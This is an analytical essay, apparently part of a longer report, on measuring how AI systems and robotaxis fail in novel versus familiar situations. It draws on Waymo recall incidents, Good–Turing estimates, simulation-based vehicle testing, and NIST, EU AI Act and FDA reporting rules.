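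One car also tried to pass a rolling roadblock, in which police weave across all the lanes to slow the traffic behind them. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused by this manoeuvre after moving to California, but slowing down anyway. Of the situations described here, the roadblock is the most likely to have been novel to the cars, though confirming that would require Waymo's logs.

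The second November recall followed a collision on 8 May. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that, according to the filing, a police officer signaled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward into the path of another vehicle. Officers directing traffic are uncommon but not new. However, the combination of a hand signal and a hidden officer may have been new. A crash rate could include this collision but would not distinguish it from other crashes at intersections.

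In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Many Waymo cars stopped at intersections and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo had designed the cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, sometimes after asking remote staff for confirmation, but so many cars asked at once that the answers came late. A single dark light was at most a rare situation for the cars, but so many at once was new. A test at a single intersection would not have revealed this problem, and neither would a crash rate, because a stopped car counts only if something hits it.

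### Whether these events overturn the average

The 271.3 million miles in Waymo's crash figures already include storms, power cuts and school buses, in proportion to how often the cars met them on the roads covered. Any injuries that unusual situations caused there would be in the total. Critics sometimes present such incidents as proof that the figures are misleading, but this is a weak argument about the past.

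Waymo's cars had about 841 fewer injury crashes than expected from the benchmark. The five recall filings describe about 39 incidents, including one known collision. Even if every incident had injured someone, Waymo's average advantage would hardly have changed.

The mixture formula can also roughly estimate how badly Waymo's cars would have to drive in new conditions to lose their average advantage over humans. Suppose Waymo enters a city where 1% of the miles involve conditions its cars have never encountered. Its overall injury rate would rise to the human benchmark only if the cars had an injury crash every 3,200 miles in those conditions, about 80 times the human average. That would be very bad driving, but a better overall average would not protect the people exposed to those conditions.

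One reason for caution is that Waymo can withdraw from difficult conditions. After the flood, it restricted service at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, and after the freeway incidents, it stopped driving on freeways. In the mixture formula, this lowers the share of unusual situations but not the failure rate in them. People keep driving in storms, and the benchmark includes their crashes. The effect on past figures is probably small, because only 5% of the human crashes in the IIHS study happened on wet roads. But the average describes a service that avoids some hazards, and it would not apply to one that had to operate in all weather.

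A run of incidents without injuries is weak evidence that the next one will be harmless. Eleven cars entered closed lanes in the autumn without a collision. If the incidents were independent, this would still be compatible with a collision risk as high as 24% each time, which is much too weak a bound to show that work crews in those lanes are safe. The incidents probably weren't independent, because all the cars run similar software. When seven of them make the same mistake on the same day, that provides less information than seven mistakes by different human drivers.

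### Failures per encounter

A rate per mile suits hazards that are present on every mile. Illegal passes of stopped school buses are better measured as a share of the stopped buses a car meets. Waymo has not published this figure. In its recall filing, the company said its Safety Board had considered how often people pass school buses illegally, but it gave neither the human rate nor its own. Waymo told FOX Business that its updated cars do better than human drivers, but outsiders can't check this without both rates.

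The violation rate depends heavily on the number of encounters. The Austin district counted 20 violations between mid-August and early December 2025, a period of about 70 school days. If Waymo's cars met ten stopped school buses a day, they illegally passed about 3% of them. If they met 100 a day, the rate was about 0.3%.

Without a count of encounters, it is also hard to tell whether the software correction worked. NHTSA observed that most incidents came after the correction, but that could be true even if the correction was quite effective. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, and the new query began a year after the correction. Suppose the correction cut the failure rate per encounter by three-quarters and the cars met equally many buses each month. Two months at the old rate would produce fewer violations than ten school months at the new one. The fleet has also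 grown, which would add more encounters. Any incidents that remain are still a reason to keep looking for other causes.

Waymo could probably calculate such rates for many situations, since its cars have to detect a school bus or a closed lane to respond to it. But when the software doesn't recognise a situation at all, as may have happened in some of the construction zones, the cars' own records omit both the encounter and the failure. Outside records, such as the video from the Austin buses or a list of planned road closures, can supply some of these missing cases.

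### The chance that the next situation is of a new kind

Rates per encounter cover only the kinds of situation someone has thought to count. A company can estimate the chance that the next encounter will be of a kind not on the list by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of encounters, which is the Good–Turing estimate from the first section.

Suppose a robotaxi company logs 2,000 unusual encounters in a week and sorts them into 150 kinds, such as a mattress on the road or a funeral procession. Forty of the kinds appear only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next unusual encounter will be of a new kind is therefore 40/2,000, or 2%.

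If we remove one encounter from the log, its kind usually still appears among the other 1,999. The exceptions are the 40 encounters that are the only ones of their kind. Each of these would have been new to a company that had seen all the rest. Since this is true of 40 of the 2,000 encounters, the next encounter should have about a 2% chance of being a new kind.

If the following week is similar, about 40 of its 2,000 encounters will be of kinds missing from the first week's log. The company can't tell from this estimate what those encounters will be or how the cars will handle them. If the cars mishandle one in 20 of them, the company can expect about two such incidents that week.

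The recall filings allow a crude version of this calculation for failures. They describe at least 13 school-bus incidents, 24 in closed freeway lanes, one flood and one collision after a hand signal. Two of these 39 incidents are the only ones of their kind, which suggests a chance of about 5% that the next such failure will be of a new kind. Counting the rolling roadblock as a separate kind raises this to about 8%. Neither estimate is very reliable, because the filings list only failures serious enough for a recall, and because the calculation assumes independent draws from one range of situations, whereas many of the incidents came in clusters.

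That assumption also fails when a company expands. Waymo notes that its current figures for both human and driverless cars include no appreciable snowfall. A log from Phoenix and Los Angeles can have a very low Good–Turing estimate because the cars have met nearly everything that happens in those cities, but it can't be used to forecast a first winter in a northern city. The company would have to start a separate log there, ideally with human supervisors in the cars, and watch how fast the share of kinds seen once falls.

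### The University of Michigan's two-part test

Testers can also look for new failures before they happen on the road. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a third-party test with two parts. One checks set skills, like a driving test, and the other searches simulated traffic for failures that nobody has listed. This division resembles the one between known and unknown scenarios in the standard ISO 21448.

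They argue that testers should not concentrate on strange situations alone, and cite a study in which more than 90% of crashes by automated vehicles involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. This is a good reason to test ordinary driving, but it doesn't show that unusual situations are safe, because the crash rate also depends on how much driving happens in each kind of situation. If 99% of driving is ordinary and accounts for 90% of crashes, the crash rate in the remaining 1% is 11 times as high.

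The first part covers 14 skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in. Two numbers define each cut-in: the distance between the cars when the other car starts to move over, and the difference in their speeds. The team took realistic values from 11,701 recorded cut-ins and graded each combination by how hard the tested car would have to brake, compared with how hard people brake. They left out trivial and impossible cases and chose more cases where the risk was high. The software runs each case three times, and it fails the skill if it collides even once. A pass comes with a stated level of confidence, but this assumes that software that handles one case will also handle similar ones.

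The second part puts the software into simulated city traffic, where other drivers make mistakes about as often as real ones do. Crashes would be so rare in such traffic that a direct measurement would take far too long. The simulation therefore makes dangerous manoeuvres by nearby cars more likely at critical moments and corrects for this afterwards. If *P*(*x*) is the natural probability of a sequence of events *x* and *q*(*x*) its probability in the test, each crash counts with the weight

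*W*(*x*) = *P*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)

For example, if a driver would normally run a red light one time in 10,000 but does so one time in ten in the test, a resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. This is the same idea as replaying more of the chatbot conversations in which failures are likely and then correcting for their true frequency.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied both parts of the test to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving program. The program passed 6 of the 14 skills. It avoided every pedestrian at a crosswalk but hit 79% of those who crossed elsewhere. The test favours risky cases, so that percentage is not a rate for real streets. In about 3,500 simulated laps, the program's estimated crash rate was 3.01 per thousand miles, about a thousand times that of human drivers.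 It therefore struggled mostly with ordinary driving, though these results don't apply to commercial systems such as Waymo's. The team also ran ten cases with a Tesla on a test track. The Tesla passed them all, but ten passes are consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%.

The search found three failures that the set cases had missed. In one, another car edged into a small roundabout, and Autoware planned a new path and then got stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in particular positions, and the developers fixed it after the team reported it. In another, Autoware did not yield when it had the right of way, and an aggressive driver hit it. In the third, it stopped at an intersection for a car that was facing a red light, because its predictions did not account for traffic lights. The developers already knew about this limitation, which was listed in Autoware's manual.

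All three involved familiar things, such as cars, roundabouts and traffic lights, in combinations that nobody had tried. The method is well suited to finding such combinations, and it might have found the collision after the hidden hand signal if the simulation had included police officers. It can't find a failure in a situation that its designers left out, and its weights require a natural probability for every event, which nobody has for events that have never occurred. The simulated traffic was also limited to daytime, dry weather and speeds up to 30 mph. The team gave Autoware the exact position of every object instead of making it use its sensors, so a car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one would still pass the test.

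## What standards and laws ask developers to report

None of the standards and laws discussed here requires a developer to publish separate failure rates for familiar and novel situations. Waymo can group its crashes by city and type, and OpenAI can forecast misbehaviour by category, without making this distinction. But several of the texts call for other breakdowns, or for information that someone else could use to calculate the two rates.

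### Results for every test item

The most far-reaching proposal comes from researchers rather than regulators. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) asks developers to break down their averages and publish the result for every test item. In one of its examples, a program that classified faces as male or female was 90% accurate overall but misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin.

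Their guidelines call for "breakdowns across features of the problem space" that researchers know or suspect affect performance. The guidelines do not mention novelty, but it clearly qualifies for a system such as AlphaFold 3, whose success rate falls steadily as complexes become less familiar. Developers still choose which features to report, but item-level results let outsiders break down performance by other features.

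Suppose a developer reports 90% accuracy on 1,000 questions and also publishes each question with the model's result. Outsiders can then label each question as familiar or novel, using their own definitions, and count the errors in each group.

| Definition of a novel question | Wrong, familiar | Wrong, novel | Familiar–novel gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published after the training cutoff | 40 of 800 (5%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 25 |
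| Far from the nearest training text | 10 of 500 (2%) | 90 of 500 (18%) | 16 |

Both rows describe the same 100 errors. If the developer had published only the first row, nobody could have calculated the second from it.

However, outsiders need more than a list of right and wrong answers. Burnell and colleagues point out that people can extract their own features only if they can obtain the test itself. The first row also requires the model's training cutoff, and the second requires its training data, which most companies keep private. Even academics rarely reported item-level results. A 2018 analysis cited in the proposal found that 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported them.

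### NIST's two kinds of accuracy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes voluntary guidance on testing AI. Its report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of a test score. Benchmark accuracy is a model's accuracy on one fixed set of questions, while generalised accuracy is its accuracy on "all potential test items similar to those included in the benchmark".

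Generalised accuracy is more uncertain than benchmark accuracy, because the test contains only a sample of the similar questions someone could have written. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, explains that two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

The report recommends estimating generalised accuracy with a generalised linear mixed model. In a simple model of this kind, the chance *p*ᵢⱼ that AI model *i* answers question *j* correctly depends on the AI model's ability *a*ᵢ and the question's difficulty *d*ⱼ:

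log(*p*ᵢⱼ / (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)) = *a*ᵢ − *d*ⱼ

The evaluator treats the question difficulties as random draws from a bell curve and estimates the curve's spread from the results. An AI model with an ability of 1.5 has an 82% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 38% chance for one of difficulty 2. Its generalised accuracy is its average chance over the whole curve, which is 78% if the difficulties have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Keller and colleagues applied the method to 22 language models and three benchmarks. It gave narrower confidence intervals than a simple average but required more assumptions.

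Generalised accuracy does not cover novel situations, despite its name. The bell curve describes questions like those in the test, so it contains no information about kinds of question the test's writers left out.

Contamination can make the estimate wrong even for similar questions. Math-Shepherd, one of the models in the GSM1k study, scored 82.6% on the public maths test GSM8K. With 1,319 questions, the 95% interval for its generalised accuracy would run from about 81% to 85%, but it scored 75.4% on GSM1k's similar new questions. The interval assumes that the test questions are a random sample of similar questions, which is no longer true if a developer has trained the model on some of them or chosen the version that does best on them.

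An evaluator could extend the equation by subtracting a term *g*ᵢ whenever a question is novel to AI model *i*. This term would then measure the performance gap between familiar and novel questions after allowing for difficulty. This works if some questions are familiar to some AI models and novel to others, as with programming problems that appeared between two models' training cutoffs. If the same questions are novel to every model, the equation can't separate the effect of novelty from that of difficulty. The question writers' difficulty ratings would be a poor substitute, since NIST found that on one benchmark they were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for AI models.

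### NIST's draft testing practices

NIST's AI 800-2 covers the whole process of running an automated test. NIST introduced it as a voluntary draft in January 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and accepted comments until 31 March. In July, an international guide that builds on AI 800-2 still cited the initial draft.

NIST's AI 800-2 draft recommends that evaluators "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results", according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). This wording leaves the decision to evaluators. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that the draft also treats internet access during a test as a contamination risk and advises evaluators not to generalise results beyond their intended scope. A developer could follow all of this advice by choosing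 an uncontaminated test of ordinary questions and saying that the score applies only to such questions. The developer would be reporting the average honestly, but readers would have no failure rate for unusual questions.

The international guide has the same gap. *Best Practice* (2026) is written for outside evaluators and comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which represents nine countries and the European Union. It warns that training on a test's contents, or even its format, can raise a model's score, and suggests keeping questions private. As a starting point, it advises evaluators to use 70–80% of a test's questions to adjust prompts and settings, and to report results only on the remaining 20–30%. This prevents evaluators from fitting the settings to the final questions. But both sets come from the same test, so the final questions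 may be no more novel than the others. The guide calls summary statistics "insufficient on their own" but asks evaluators only to keep full records, not to publish them.

Two responses to NIST's draft asked for it to require different breakdowns. The *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other organisations, asked for separate results by race, sex, disability and other legally protected characteristics.

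The Princeton University researchers asked for separate measures of reliability. They had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, and wanted reports to cover four properties:

- consistency, or whether a model behaves the same way when it repeats a task
- robustness to changes in wording, surroundings or tools
- predictability, or whether a model can tell when it is likely to fail
- safety, or how much harm its failures do

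The robustness figures come closest to reporting performance on familiar and novel situations separately. They compare results on a task with results on an altered version, such as one with reworded instructions or a tool that stops responding. AI agents often coped with broken tools but failed when someone phrased the same request differently. The altered tasks are similar to the originals, so good results on them would not show how an agent handles a new kind of task.

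### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. For high-risk systems, *Recital 74*, part of the Act's explanatory text, says that "the expected level of performance metrics should be declared" in the instructions for use. A single accuracy figure would satisfy that wording. Article 13 also requires developers to disclose known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect the expected accuracy, but a written warning without a failure rate would probably be enough. Further technical standards, guidelines and benchmarks are meant to specify how to measure robustness, and *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) offers its analysis as input to that work.

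More detailed rules apply to the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can comply by following a Code of Practice, though Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they can also use other suitable means. The Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026. The safety chapter's lead drafters expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

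The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires companies that sign the Code to give the EU's AI Office "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks". Systemic risks are large-scale risks such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. Companies must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If 2% of an evaluation's inputs are novel, five random samples have a 90% chance of including none of them. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it would need about 150 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one novel input. If the model fails on 5% of novel inputs, the office would need about 3,000 samples for the same chance of seeing one of those failures.

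Other parts of the chapter deal with novelty without using the word. Companies must include open-ended testing that looks for unexpected behaviour. They must describe the foreseeable conditions under which their case for the model's safety would no longer hold, and update the report if the model's use changes materially. Evaluations must also have external validity, meaning their results are a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test. The European Commission text suggests documenting how varied the test environment is and how it differs from the real world as one way to demonstrate this. A company could do all of this without measuring how often the model fails when conditions differ.

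The public may learn less than the AI Office does. The chapter requires companies to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Companies may remove details that are commercially sensitive or whose release would weaken their safeguards.

### Known and unknown driving scenarios

ISO 21448, the driving standard from the first section, comes closest to making developers treat familiar and novel situations separately. It sorts scenarios into four groups by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and sets different duties for known and unknown scenarios.

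This does not produce a table of failure rates for the four groups, because an unknown scenario becomes known as soon as a tester records it. The developer can only estimate how many unknown scenarios remain, for example from how often new test drives reveal hazards not yet on the list. The standard also concerns the developer's own argument that the car is safe, so a company can follow it and still publish nothing more than its total miles and crashes.

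### Medical AI at new hospitals

Hospitals have different patients, scanners and procedures. If a hospital supplied no data for developing an AI device that reads scans, it is a novel situation for that device, and evaluators can easily identify it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covers such devices in its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), whose recommendations are not binding. The agency has put the final version on its "B-list" of planned guidance.

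The FDA draft says that a device's labelling should explain performance across "important subgroups". These generally include patient characteristics such as age and sex, as well as "geographic sites, and data collection equipment". It also recommends that the labelling name the study sites for both the development and validation data. A reader with both lists and results for each site could separate performance at familiar hospitals from performance at novel ones.

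Manufacturers can follow the labelling advice without marking which validation sites are new. A manufacturer that tested its device only at the hospitals where the device was developed could report results for every site and still have none for a new hospital. Another could report by region and pool a new hospital's results with those of older ones. Suppose a device finds 95% of tumours at four development hospitals and 85% at one new hospital, with equal numbers of patients at each. Its average is 93%, but the 85% is more relevant to future customers because nearly all of them are new hospitals, though one hospital is a small sample of those that might buy the device.

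### Arguments against a duty to report separately

A law that required "results on novel situations" would be hard to apply, because **novelty has no agreed definition**. Civil rights law defines the characteristics in the NFHA letter, but companies could choose their own reference material, distance measure and threshold for novelty. Regulators could set a definition in fields where a good one exists, such as counting hospitals as novel if they supplied no development data. Elsewhere they could require companies to state the definition they used. MLex's *NIST seeks input on draft version of US AI documentation standards* (2026) reports that NIST is drafting templates for public documentation of AI models and datasets, and these could include a line for the definition. Readers still could not compare two companies' rates unless the definitions matched.

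**Small samples** are a problem even with a good definition. If a model fails one of 20 novel questions, its measured failure rate is 5%, with a 95% interval from about 0.1% to 25%. Leaving this figure out does not make the system's behaviour any less uncertain, and the wide interval at least shows buyers that the system has had little testing on novel questions. A company could still reasonably say that the figure will mislead people. The FDA draft calls for a confidence interval with every performance estimate. Evaluators can also include more novel questions than a random sample would, then correct for their true frequency when calculating the average.

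Dividing results into many groups also produces gaps by chance. With 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Burnell and colleagues recommend choosing the important features in advance, correcting for the number of comparisons and using large, varied tests. They concede that labelling every item takes a lot of work. It probably takes less than it did in 2023, because language models can now do much of the labelling, as GPT-4o did for the 16,108 questions in Zhou and colleagues' study.

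Companies might also **choose a definition of novelty that makes their results look better**. In the first section's example, a looser definition cut the failure rate on novel situations from 5% to 2.6% without any change to the system. If companies had to report only the gap between the two rates, they could even shrink it by doing worse on familiar situations. The rule should therefore require both rates and the number of cases behind each. Companies could register their definition before the test, a practice that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends for evaluations in general. They could also report results for each test item, so that others could apply a different definition afterwards. Neither measure helps if a company leaves out the situations its system handles worst. Finding those takes outside testers or independent records, such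 as the school-bus videos in Austin.

The hardest objection to answer is that some tests need to stay private. If an evaluator publishes the questions, developers can train on them, and the questions stop being novel. Publishing test prompts about weapons could also help people who want to build weapons. Burnell and colleagues accept that some results have to stay private. One compromise is to publish each item's result, date, category and distance from the training data, but not its text. Outsiders could then move the threshold between familiar and novel items, but could not apply their own distance measure.

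A regulator could see the rest in confidence. The Code of Practice already gives the AI Office unredacted reports, except where national security law prevents it. Alternatively, a third party could hold the test. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes a programme, due to start in summer 2026, that tests volunteers' models on hidden data and publishes the scores. At first it will cover only quantum dots, genomics and events in videos. NIST warns that results "should not be expected to be similar to new data and tasks". Hiding a test keeps its questions out of the training data, but the test measures performance on novel situations only if its owner includes such situations and reports the scores on them separately.
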